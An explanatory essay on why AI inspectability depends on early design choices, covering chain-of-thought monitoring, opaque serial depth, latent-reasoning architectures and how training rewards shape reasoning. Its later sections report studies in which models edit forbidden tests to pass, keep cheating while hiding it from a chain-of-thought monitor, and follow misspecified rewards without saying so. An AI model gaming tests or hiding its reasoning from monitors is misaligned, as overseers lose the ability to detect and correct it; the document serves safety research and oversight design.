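# Why inspectability requirements have to be fixed before a model is built

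## What inspection relies on and when it is decided

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and increasingly takes actions on a computer, using billions of numbers. Its developers set up a training process that determines these numbers, so no person chooses them. An engineer can look up the rule behind a piece of ordinary software's behaviour because somebody wrote it, but has to investigate to explain a language model's behaviour. Inspectability is how far people or their tools can find out what a model computes, why it acts as it does and where that came from.

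On one view, developers have to fix their inspectability requirements before they build a model, because the choices they make early determine what an examiner can see later. Whether this is right depends on what those choices are and how hard each one is to undo.

### How a language model is made

Building a model begins with choosing its architecture, the fixed layout of its computation. Nearly all current language models use some form of the transformer, a design that passes text through a stack of layers. The architecture determines the number of layers, how they connect and what information can travel from one step to the next. The model's knowledge is stored in the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the layers, rather than in the architecture. The weights start out random.

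Next the developer collects data such as web pages, books and computer code. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. A large run can last months, so developers are reluctant to repeat one.

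A pretrained model can continue a text but is a poor assistant until it goes through post-training. This usually includes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The order varies among the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training alters language models. Apertus 1.5 8B went through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, training on preferences between answers and then a final alignment stage, while one branch of the OLMo 3 family went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report.

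In the next stage, deployment, the weights normally stop changing, and the developer connects the model to tools, gives it some form of memory and decides which logs to keep.

### What an auditor can look at

While a model processes an input, its layers compute long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Anyone with the weights can record all of them, but it is hard to know what they mean.

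The chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts, is much easier to read. It exists because models, like people, need to work through hard problems in steps. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe a monitor that reads these steps and intervenes if they express a worrying intention. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the reasoning can catch misbehaviour far better than watching actions and outputs alone.

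An audit is a structured examination of a model, by its developer or an outsider, for faults or unwanted tendencies. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines audits more narrowly, requiring independence, and distinguishes them from auditability, which covers the design features, processes and traceable records that make an audit possible. An audit can happen at any time, but auditability in this sense depends partly on how the model was built. Monitoring is the related activity of observing a model in use. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it works as intended.

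Post-hoc interpretability methods try to explain a finished model as it is, so people can wait to choose a method until they have a question. An inherently interpretable model is one that its developer trained so that specified explanations are part of its computation. The developer has to decide to do this before or during training.

### The Loss of Oversight report

In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a survey of what all this checking depends on. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, NGOs and universities, and added a literature review and their own analysis. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the institute's summary, sorts the places where overseers find evidence into four surfaces:

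- internal activations
- the chain of thought
- external actions, meaning what the system does to the world around it
- communication between AI systems

The institute judges that existing techniques largely work on today's systems, but they rely on properties that future models may not have. Current models reason in text, have a limited ability to game evaluations, and have internal representations that humans can interpret to a useful degree. The researchers identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. They concluded that its foundations will probably erode unless developers intervene, and that newer methods are still too immature to fill the gap. Simple probes, which are small classifiers that read activations, have begun to appear in some production systems, but more ambitious tools for looking inside a model remain experimental.

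In a personal view given alongside the report, lead author Taylor is less worried about the present than about the future. Taylor thinks overseers can usually catch today's models when they deliberately do something bad. The hard cases are faults the model is unaware of, such as an isolated backdoor (a hidden trigger that sets off unwanted behaviour).

All of this was expert judgement, and the ratings of likelihood and severity cover only the period before AI research is fully automated. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published measurements of the same properties, taken from pre-release tests of frontier models, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). They found many of the properties weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. The hardest problems previous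 models could solve take a strong competition student about 6 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese press account of the results, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A separate test on a broader set of tasks supports the same conclusion. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes. It cites AISI's mathematics figure as 30 minutes rather than 40. The estimate is loose because the model came close to the ceiling of the task set. The forecast made with data up to April 2026 was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade, so a limit that looked safe for several years lasted only a few months.

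The experts disagreed on several points that affect how much early decisions matter. One was whether architectures with latent reasoning, which is multi-step reasoning carried in activations and never written as text, will replace those that reason in text. Another was whether watching and blocking actions is enough to prevent harm; if it is, losing the chain of thought matters less. Some doubted that honeypots, staged scenarios meant to tempt a model into misbehaving, are good evidence of real behaviour. The experts also disagreed about whether a model trained to be honest and transparent stays so outside its training environment. If it does, developers can add inspectability quite late.

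### Which decisions come early, and what undoing them takes

The institute's advice to developers is mostly about what to do before anyone needs the evidence. It recommends keeping the most informative and fragile surfaces out of training so that they remain an independent check, keeping reasoning and memory in text where possible, and keeping logs good enough to reproduce an incident. Each of these belongs to a particular stage. The estimates below of how hard each choice is to reverse are rough judgements, not measurements.

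| Decision | Stage | What it fixes for later inspection | What reversing it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether multi-step reasoning runs through text or stays in activations | Architecture | How much of the reasoning a monitor can read | A new pretraining run if the layout itself has to change; more training if the developer added latent reasoning to an existing text model |
| Whether to force simpler internals, for instance by letting few units be active at once | Architecture and pretraining | Whether parts of the network match explanations specified in advance | A new pretraining run for the full effect; more training might achieve part of it |
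| Whether memory takes the form of text or of vectors (lists of numbers) | Architecture and product design | Whether investigators can read what the model stored | A setting if the model can still use text storage; otherwise more training |
| Which documents go in, and whether anyone keeps a record of them | Data collection | Whether auditors can trace a behaviour to its source | A new pretraining run with proper records |
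| Whether to save checkpoints, copies of the weights at intermediate points | Pretraining and post-training | Whether auditors can tell when a behaviour appeared | A repeat of the stages concerned |
| Which behaviour and which text to reward | Reinforcement learning | Whether the chain of thought remains independent evidence | More training, preferably from a checkpoint that predates the reward |
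| Which logs to keep | Deployment | Whether investigators can reconstruct an incident | A setting, for future incidents only |
| Which tests count, and what result is a pass | Any time before the results | Whether a pass carries weight | No training, but a fresh test that nobody has seen the model take |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes a similar range of remedies for problems that overseers find, from modifying the model or changing the data pipeline to full retraining.

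How hard a decision is to reverse has little to do with how hard it is to make. Saving a checkpoint only takes some storage, but developers can't easily recover one they didn't save. *Represented but misread* applied the same comparison to six pretrained models and their finished versions, but it could follow the change step by step only for the three whose developers had also released checkpoints from each stage of post-training. Some developers now publish the full record of training as a matter of policy. *Olmo 3* (2025) came with its data, code and intermediate checkpoints, which lets outsiders trace a reasoning chain back to the original training data. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies weights from every major stage, with the stated aim of letting others audit each one.

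Only some of the decisions in the table precede pretraining. Rewards and logs are chosen months later. If capability gains keep moving into post-training, a growing share of what matters to an auditor will still be undecided when pretraining ends. Those choices only have to be made before the relevant stage starts, rather than before the model is built. Architecture does have to be chosen before the model is built, and some of its effects can be calculated in advance. For example, Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a measure of the longest chain of computation that passes through no human-readable step.

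### Three versions of the thesis

The claim that inspectability has to be settled before a model is built can mean quite different things, and evidence that would refute one version would not affect another.

The strong version of the claim is that some inspectability, once lost, cannot be recovered by any amount of work on the finished model. A new pretraining run does not count as recovery, since it produces a different model and leaves the old one unexplained. The claim is almost obviously true for records, because a developer who kept no list of the training data cannot reconstruct it in full from the weights. Whether it is true for reasoning and internal states is an open question. The evidence against it would be a tool that reliably recovers hidden reasoning from finished models, tested on models whose reasoning the experimenters already know.

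Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied two leading latent reasoning models and found that the latent steps were often unnecessary for the models' predictions. In those cases there was little hidden reasoning to recover, so success at reading such a model would be weak evidence that we could read one that depends on its hidden steps. Convincingly refuting the claim that inspectability requirements have to be fixed before a model is built would require evidence from models that do.

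On the moderate version of the claim, recovery is possible but costs much more than designing for inspection at the start. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, an essay in favour of building interpretability in, gives the usual reason, which is that faults develop during training and it is easier to grow a bonsai into shape than to prune a mature tree into one. This is only an analogy, and the essay acknowledges that confident claims in this area outrun the evidence. It also gives a counterargument, that constraining the architecture may reduce what the model can do, by an amount the developer discovers only after paying for the training run. The moderate version is therefore wrong if retrofits turn out to be no more expensive than early design once lost performance is counted against early design.

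The case for fixing inspectability requirements before a model is built would also be much weaker if ordinary development produced enough inspectability by default. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that AI systems doing research leave logs, chains of thought and activations behind, which makes their work easier to audit than the same work by humans. This is a fair point about today's systems, but it depends on the readable reasoning that AISI classes as contingent.

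The weak version is only that people must choose the tests and the passing score before they know the results. Otherwise, a developer with a finished model and a launch date can choose whichever standard the model meets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) follows a related engineering practice in the order of its chapter on building trustworthy systems, which moves from specifying the system's purpose to building it and then verifying that it works as specified. If standards chosen after the results were known had a record of predicting later failures as well as standards fixed beforehand, that would be evidence against the weak version. If auditors made most of their important discoveries with tests that nobody had thought to specify, that would limit the weak version without refuting it, because a developer can commit to some tests in advance and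 still leave auditors free to run others.

It is the easiest of the three to accept, and it gives the least support to the idea that requirements must be set before the model is built. A developer could satisfy it with a model finished the previous year by writing down the tests a week before running them.

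## Architecture and the reasoning it can hide

The strong and moderate versions of the claim depend heavily on architecture, because a developer can't replace a model's architecture a week before a test. An ordinary transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to output text, which people can usually read. This limit makes its reasoning easier to inspect, but several newer designs remove it.

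### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A transformer writes one token at a time, and each token takes one forward pass through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, both for the current token and for earlier ones, whose results the software keeps in a store called the KV cache. At the top, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then picks one and feeds it into the bottom layer for the next pass.

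The chosen token is the only thing that passes from the top layer back to the bottom. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that it can carry little information. The top layer outputs a list of numbers, often thousands of them, while a token from a vocabulary of 262,144 entries (the size used by Google's Gemma 3 models) holds at most 18 bits. Results that the model didn't write down stay in the cache, but only layers above the one that produced them can read them.

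Suppose a task has 500 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and there is no shortcut. A model with 60 layers will run out of layers long before it finishes. So it has to write out an intermediate result, read it back in at the first layer and continue, much as a person does long division on paper.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) gives two reasons why a model's reasoning might show up in its text. On hard tasks the model needs to write out its reasoning, and on easier ones it may do so out of habit. The need is the better foundation for a safety argument, because a model can lose a habit. If the most dangerous things a model could do require long planning, and that planning has to go through the text, a monitor that reads the text has a good chance of catching them. The argument also assumes that the text means what it appears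 to mean. Korbak and colleagues base this assumption on pretraining, which teaches a model to use words roughly as people do.

*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tested several models that answer in a single pass, using both questions that a single pass can solve and questions that need reasoning. Every model scored 21 to 38 percentage points lower on the questions that need reasoning. Starting from a base model that had already learned to reason made almost no difference. On the real-task questions, one 4-billion-parameter model scored 87.2% with one base and 87.4% with the other. The base model used what it had learned about reasoning only when it wrote tokens.

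Some researchers have given models filler tokens, such as rows of dots, to give them more computation before they answer. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains why these tokens, which carry no content, have limited value. They add more positions for the model to work on in parallel, but no position can pass a finished result back to the first layer. Filler therefore helps only with tasks that a model can split into parallel pieces.

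Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their argument shows only that some of the reasoning on a hard task must appear in the text. The incriminating part could still be hidden. A model might also come to use words in ways that people can't decode. And nobody knows whether the worst harms require long reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work.

### Measuring the hidden stretch

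*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, March 2026) proposes a way to measure the length of the longest stretch of computation with no human-readable step in it. This length is called opaque serial depth.

The three researchers, who are at Google DeepMind, borrowed a measure called circuit depth from the theory of computation. They used it instead of the simpler method of counting layers because engineers don't agree on what a layer is, and some layers do more work in sequence than others. They treat the model as a circuit of tiny operations, each taking at most two numbers, and measure the longest path through it. Work done in parallel doesn't lengthen the path. For example, adding 1,024 numbers takes only ten rounds, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, until one number is left.

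Strictly, a model's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing. The size limit rules out a gigantic table listing every input with its answer. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is practically impossible, but the depth of any such circuit is an upper limit. The researchers calculated upper limits by hand of 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model they examined and 11,662 for the largest. They also released a calculator that runs in seconds and gives limits about 28% higher.

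The calculator needs only the architecture, so a developer can use it before training a model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used it to calculate a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some parts of the network for each token. The depth was 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of weights per token.

All of these numbers depend on which steps are counted as readable by people, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether a step lets people answer questions about the model's reasoning, but this requires a finished model. The other is to look at how training shaped the step. If training pushed it to imitate human writing, its meaning is probably close to what a human reader would take it to be.

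Redwood Research turned the approach based on training into a set of rules. The result is NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A step counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that step. Code and images count as well as text.
- The developer hasn't added outputs with no meaning from pretraining, such as vectors or invented tokens.
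- The developer hasn't changed the model so that it uses its tokens to encode some other kind of data, such as its own activations.

Redwood adds that training must not treat the step's output as a continuous quantity and adjust it to suit later layers, although this mostly follows from the other conditions.

An assessor can check all of this from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment settings, and so can determine NLS depth before training starts. The drawback is that the measure ignores what ordinary training later does to the text. If reinforcement learning turns a model's reasoning into gibberish, its NLS depth stays the same. Redwood considered requiring the text to stay legible but decided against it, partly because a developer couldn't know in advance whether it would, and partly because the rule would encourage developers to train models to produce text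 that merely looks clean.

### The formula and a worked example

For an ordinary transformer whose layers all attend to the full context, Redwood gives this approximation:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model) and S is the length of the context in tokens. The half-brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because most of the depth comes from adding up long lists in pairs, as in the example with 1,024 numbers.

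For a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, log₂ of the width is 13 and log₂ of the context length is 17. Each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, so the 60 layers contribute 5,160 in total.

The number of layers matters far more than anything else in the formula. Doubling the width adds 4 to each layer's 86, and doubling the context adds 1. Doubling the number of layers, or running all of them twice, doubles the total to 10,320. If the model instead takes 1,000 reasoning steps without writing any text, each step adds a full pass and the total is about 5.2 million.

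The formula is also close for a real model, giving 1,976 for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, compared with 1,954 from Redwood's more careful count. Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 4,490 for the same model because they allow fewer kinds of operation to count as a single step, so figures from the two methods can't be mixed. For models with secret architectures, Redwood recommends stating depth as a multiple of a known model's depth, with both calculated the same way.

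Ordinary scaling raises depth slowly. In open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights used per token. If that continues and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will rise about 22% a year and double every three to four years. Among open models that reason in text, Redwood found none with an NLS depth above 17,000.

The measure has some known faults. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores unusually high because each of its 61 layers repeats a small balancing calculation many times. These repetitions add 12,200 to the depth, although each calculation handles only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned. Redwood accepts that this is a flaw in its definition, but thinks a developer could easily justify leaving such steps out and that errors of this size are small next to the jumps that matter most.

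### What other designs do to depth

The table applies the formula to the same 60-layer model under different designs. The figures are rough, and the larger ones describe hypothetical systems.

| Design | What carries results back without readable text | Approximate NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Nothing | 5,160 |
| Looped transformer, all layers run twice | The output of the first run | 10,320 |
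| Continuous latent reasoning, 1,000 steps | The top layer's output, in place of a token | 5.2 million |
| Full-bandwidth transformer, 1,000 tokens | The top layer's output, alongside each token | 5.2 million |
| Text diffusion passing on only tokens, 48 rounds | Nothing | 5,200 |
| Text diffusion passing on vectors too, 48 rounds | A vector for each position | 250,000 |
| Memory made of vectors | Whatever the model stored | No fixed limit |

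**Looped transformers** run some of their layers several times before producing each token. A 60-layer stack run twice is as deep as 120 layers run once, so a modest loop isn't very different from an ordinary transformer with more layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a post about reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped model, includes an AI-compiled survey of the research. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, averaged 32 loops in training. Of two later models, Ouro used four loops and Loopie, the largest in the survey at 20 billion parameters, used two.

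Unlike extra layers, more loops may be possible to add after training. Huginn could run with 64 loops after training, twice its training average, but other looped models become unpredictable when they exceed the number they trained with. If a model can run with extra loops, a depth figure calculated before training holds only as long as nobody changes the number of loops. In a variant where different loops share one cache, early loops on a new token can read the results of late loops on previous tokens, so depth grows with the length of the text.

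**Continuous latent reasoning** drops the written steps. In COCONUT, a method from Meta, the model feeds the top layer's output straight back in as the next input, without choosing a token. It does this for a number of steps before returning to text, and each step adds another full pass through the model to the hidden computation. A related method, abstract chain of thought, uses discrete tokens, but they are newly invented and have no connection to human language, and Redwood counts those steps as unreadable too.

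Training a model to skip written steps and answer at once does not change its depth, because the model still has only one pass to produce the answer, as *Ceiling of a Task* also notes.

**Full-bandwidth transformers** keep writing ordinary tokens but send the top layer's output back down alongside each one. Wang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models of this kind matched or came close to standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and they often wrote shorter reasoning. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) describes a similar design that predicts text as well as a transformer with three loops while making only one pass per token. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to want these designs.

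Wang and colleagues state that their method adds no serial depth when the model is writing, whereas Redwood treats it as one of the most worrying designs. Both are right, because Wang and colleagues count total depth and Redwood counts depth that bypasses readable tokens. A model that writes 1,000 tokens makes 1,000 passes with or without the method, so the total depth is about the same. But in a standard model, information from one pass can reach the bottom layer of the next only through a token that people can read. A full-bandwidth model adds a second route that avoids the tokens and can run the whole length of the text.

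Developers can also make this choice later than the word "architecture" suggests. Wang and colleagues used the standard method for roughly the first three-quarters of training and then added the feedback, so a developer could put off the decision until late in pretraining. The finished model can also run with the feedback switched off, though it performs somewhat worse. A developer who accepts that could get the text bottleneck back without retraining.

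**Memory made of vectors** limits hidden reasoning the least. If a model can read a stored vector, work on it and store the result, each item in memory may depend on any amount of earlier hidden work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that neither the model's size nor the length of its text limits the depth of this work. Memory stored as readable text doesn't have this effect.

A design can also pass hidden information along and still be fairly shallow. Redwood counts only a moderate increase in depth for Mamba models, because a much shorter parallel calculation can produce the same result as carrying a vector from token to token, even though that process resembles hidden reasoning.

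### DiffusionGemma

Text diffusion models start with a block of random tokens and improve the whole block over a series of rounds, rather than writing from left to right. If only tokens pass from one round to the next, people can read what each round starts from, and the depth of computation between readable points stays close to that of one pass. Google's DiffusionGemma also passes on a vector for each position, which nobody can read directly.

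*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepMind's calculator to work out the model's depth under two assumptions. If the information passed between rounds is unreadable, the hidden stretch covers all 48 rounds and the depth is 608,016, which is 28.6 times the matching Gemma 4 model's depth of 21,235. If the information is readable, the depth falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, so the higher figure is about three times the depth in practice.

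The researchers then tested which assumption was right. Each vector is a blend of the model's representations of possible tokens, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. They kept only the most probable tokens in the blend and evened out the rest so that these could carry no information. With just the top eight tokens, or just those with a probability above 3%, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science, so it evidently didn't need whatever else the vectors might have contained.

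The researchers also used 800 real user prompts to check what the remaining tokens were. With the 3% cut-off, more than 85% of them matched or resembled a word at or near the same position in the final text, even in the earliest rounds, so they were mostly guesses at that text. The top-eight version was less reassuring because it let through many tokens that the researchers couldn't explain. These may be noise, but the researchers couldn't rule out that they carried hidden reasoning.

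DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored about the same on a set of monitorability tests. This may be partly because long answers span several blocks, and each new block starts from the finished text of the previous ones.

Someone who reads only the final text can still miss reasoning that happened during the rounds. In one example, the researchers asked for a number sequence where each term depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final 3. DiffusionGemma sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the next numbers, and only then replaced it, so the answer didn't show a digit that the calculation needed.

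This is evidence against the strong version of the claim. The design looked opaque, yet researchers made most of it readable after training without changing the weights. But the design helped them, because DiffusionGemma turns its output into token probabilities before passing it on, which keeps the vectors close to the model's representations of words. Engels and colleagues warn that a different design, or a lot of reinforcement learning, could produce a much more opaque model.

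Redwood still classes DiffusionGemma as having high NLS depth because its rules consider only a model's design, not what people later manage to read. This makes the measure cautious and, in this case, too pessimistic. Redwood argues that this kind of interpretation probably won't fully replace readable reasoning and will work less well on larger models, but the study doesn't test this prediction.

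### How shallow is shallow enough?

A limit on hidden reasoning is useful only if a model can't do anything dangerous within it. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute doubts that the usual limits are tight enough. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes him as saying that the circuit complexity experts he has asked so far agree that a depth limit does little good unless it is "very low". Irving calls a limit in the hundreds, which the post interprets as hundreds of layers, "a fake bound".

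Others would allow much more hidden computation. Fabien Roger, who studies AI safety, once defined a model as relying mainly on text if its answer involves no hidden chain of more than 100,000 serial operations. Roger counts about 400 such operations in one pass of GPT-3, so a model like that could loop 250 times and still qualify. The two positions differ so much because theory doesn't establish how much a trained model can achieve at a given depth.

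Measurements of finished models give a more direct answer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to do it, and defines a time horizon as the task length at which an AI agent succeeds with a given reliability. In June 2026, Gould, Ward and colleagues' *Think Fast* applied this measure to models that had to answer without a chain of thought. According to the post on Astra, whose author took part in that work, increasing the number of layers by a factor of 1.3 was enough to double this horizon. The author isn't very confident in the exact number, because the experiments on open models had several confounding factors.

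Still, the number is some evidence for Irving's point. If running the layers again were as good as adding new ones, running the stack twice would lengthen the horizon about sixfold, though the post's author expects loops to help less than that. Even so, a change that looks small next to a latent reasoning model's 5.2 million could considerably expand what a model can do unseen.

GPT-6 Astra's results suggest the same. OpenAI's chief scientist puts its depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but it far exceeded forecasts for work without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives an outer range of 8 minutes to 1 hour for that horizon, and reports much higher scores on tasks that need many sequential steps, such as following a chain of look-ups. Redwood thinks Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, so depth may explain some of the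 improvement. Better training could also explain some of it, and a measure based on architecture can't detect better training.

Time horizons can't replace depth, though, because nobody can measure them until the model exists. The results also depend on how hard testers work to draw out the model's abilities. Testers may underestimate the model if they put in too little effort, or teach it something new if they give it too much extra training. A developer choosing between designs has only the depth figure to go on, and can check the choice against the time horizon later.

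### When the reasoning is written down and still misleads

Low depth forces a model to write during long tasks, but the text may not mention what an auditor is looking for. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues from a review of the evidence for the working hypothesis that even ordinary models reason mainly in their activations and that the text reports this reasoning imperfectly. The argument from necessity can still hold if this is true, because it needs only some of the reasoning to go through the text, but the hypothesis is a reason to check how much does.

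Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They gave small open models hard classification tasks, such as using a patient's records to choose among ten thyroid conditions, and looked only at cases where a model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without writing its reasoning. Then they removed one fact from the record, such as the patient's sex, and sampled about a thousand reasoning chains with and without it to see how often the answer changed.

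For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a factor in its written reasoning. To test whether it applied these facts only at the end, after its visible reasoning, the researchers added each fact only at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for thyroxine, so most of the influence seems to have come in during the reasoning. How it did so is an open question. It could have been through a slight bias spread over many steps, or through a few isolated steps that dealt with the fact.

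Neither would need a long hidden chain, so a low opaque serial depth wouldn't rule them out. Bürger and colleagues suspect that monitoring becomes reliable when a behaviour needs many consecutive passes devoted to it. A detailed plan for sabotage would probably need that many, but a prejudice might not. The researchers haven't tested this idea, and their experiments used harmless behaviours and models of at most 31 billion parameters.

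Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (August 2026) raise a different doubt, about whether hidden reasoning is harder to monitor at all. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, they compared versions of one small model that answered directly, reasoned in text or reasoned in vectors. They added the correct answer to the question as the user's guess, then asked various monitors whether this had changed the model's answer.

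In mathematics, when the model followed the hint, its answer contradicted its written working 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise, so a monitor that read the working did well. On common-sense questions, the model could usually write a plausible argument for the hinted answer, and reading the reasoning gave little advantage.

Access to the model's internals also mattered. The most consistent monitor was a probe on the activations at the answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.91 on mathematics problems from a new source for the model that reasoned in text, and 0.87 and 0.85 for the two that reasoned in vectors. It was less reliable on new common-sense questions, scoring 0.76 for the text model and 0.74 and 0.53 for the vector models.

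So a model that hides its reasoning may still be possible to monitor, at least for someone with full access to it. But the study is a weak test of the worry behind opaque serial depth. Copying a hint takes hardly any reasoning, and the evidence of copying is visible in the answer. The model had only 1 billion parameters, and the researchers had trained it to follow hints. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found that models of this kind often don't need their latent steps. A probe that detects a copied answer might not detect a plan worked out over thousands of hidden steps.

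Even with this result, Ferreira and colleagues suggest that designers of latent reasoning models should make monitorability a requirement from the start. Designers could, for example, set aside some of the hidden steps and train those to reveal the behaviour that a monitor needs to detect.

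## Training rewards and what a model shows

A model with low opaque serial depth has to write during long tasks, but what it writes depends on training. Reinforcement learning matters most, because badly chosen rewards can make the chain of thought hard to read even when the architecture made a readable one possible.

### How a score reaches the reasoning

Suppose a model is being trained to repair a program so that its tests pass. It makes eight attempts, each a chain of thought followed by a solution. Two attempts pass and score 1, and six fail and score 0, so the average is 0.25. A common algorithm subtracts that average from each score, which leaves +0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure. It then makes every token in the passing attempts a little more probable and every token in the failing attempts a little less probable. This includes the chain-of-thought tokens, even if the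 grader received only the solution.

Training puts direct pressure on a model's reasoning when the grader reads that reasoning. If the grader marks down any attempt whose reasoning admits to cheating, an honest success still scores well, but so does an attempt that cheats without mentioning it. Training reinforces both, and unmentioned cheating may be easier to learn than an honest solution.

Even when the grader sees only the answer, training puts indirect pressure on the reasoning. The same weights write both, so training a model to give acceptable-looking answers may also make its reasoning look acceptable. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues list this among several subtle pressures in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). OpenAI describes another route, in which a model may score better by never starting a line of thought that tends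 to end in low-scoring answers. Drori and colleagues published a paper on the subject in November 2025, *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought*.

### When the grader reads the reasoning

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI first measured how useful a model's reasoning was for monitoring it. A frontier model in training had found two ways to pass coding tasks without solving them, and both worked in nearly every training environment. The researchers could count these cases afterwards with a simple text search. Their monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than the one it monitored. It caught 60% of the cases when it was given only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it was also given the chain of thought, with a similar share of false alarms.

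The researchers then trained a smaller model on coding tasks where it could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after the researchers undid its changes to the tests. When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model cheated more and more often, and the cheating was plain in its chain of thought. By about halfway through training, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught almost every case.

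In a second version, the model earned the reward only if it passed the tests and didn't trigger the monitor. This model wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it.

Adding the monitor to the reward clearly helped early in training but did harm later. A developer would struggle to see when that happened, because the monitor raises no alarms whether the model has become honest or has just stopped mentioning its cheating. The researchers could tell the difference only because their tasks included a separate check for cheating. They concluded that developers may have to keep the chain of thought out of the reward and accept a monitorability tax, which is the performance or money a developer gives up to keep a model monitorable.

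The experiment deliberately used a weak monitor that couldn't see the model's actions, and the cheating was simple. Baker and colleagues expect complicated cheating to be harder to carry out without writing about it, at least for current models.

### When the grader sees only the answer

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested whether a badly chosen reward could do similar damage without any grader reading the reasoning. They trained three open models with rewards that contradicted the task:

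- The prompt set a word limit, and the reward went to answers that exceeded it.
- The prompt asked for a fair comparison of two answers that people had rated equally, and the reward favoured the one from a Gemini model.
- The prompt asked for correct code, and the reward went to code that passed some tests and failed others.

The models did what the incorrect reward favoured 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for copies trained on a correct reward. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of these cases. On the first task, a model could reason mainly about how to stay within the length limit and then write three times that length. On the coding task, the reasoning in some runs shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

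Nobody had penalised these models for being candid, yet they kept discussing what the prompt asked for in their reasoning while their answers followed the reward. Reasoning could also become less informative even without a conflict between the prompt and the reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, this happened in two of the three models. The third model's reasoning became more informative because it tended to list the many topics the answer would cover.

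Rewards that nearly always oppose the instructions are an extreme case. In ordinary training, a faulty reward probably agrees with the task most of the time, so the effect may be much weaker. Still, the result means that a rule against grading the chain of thought doesn't fully protect it.

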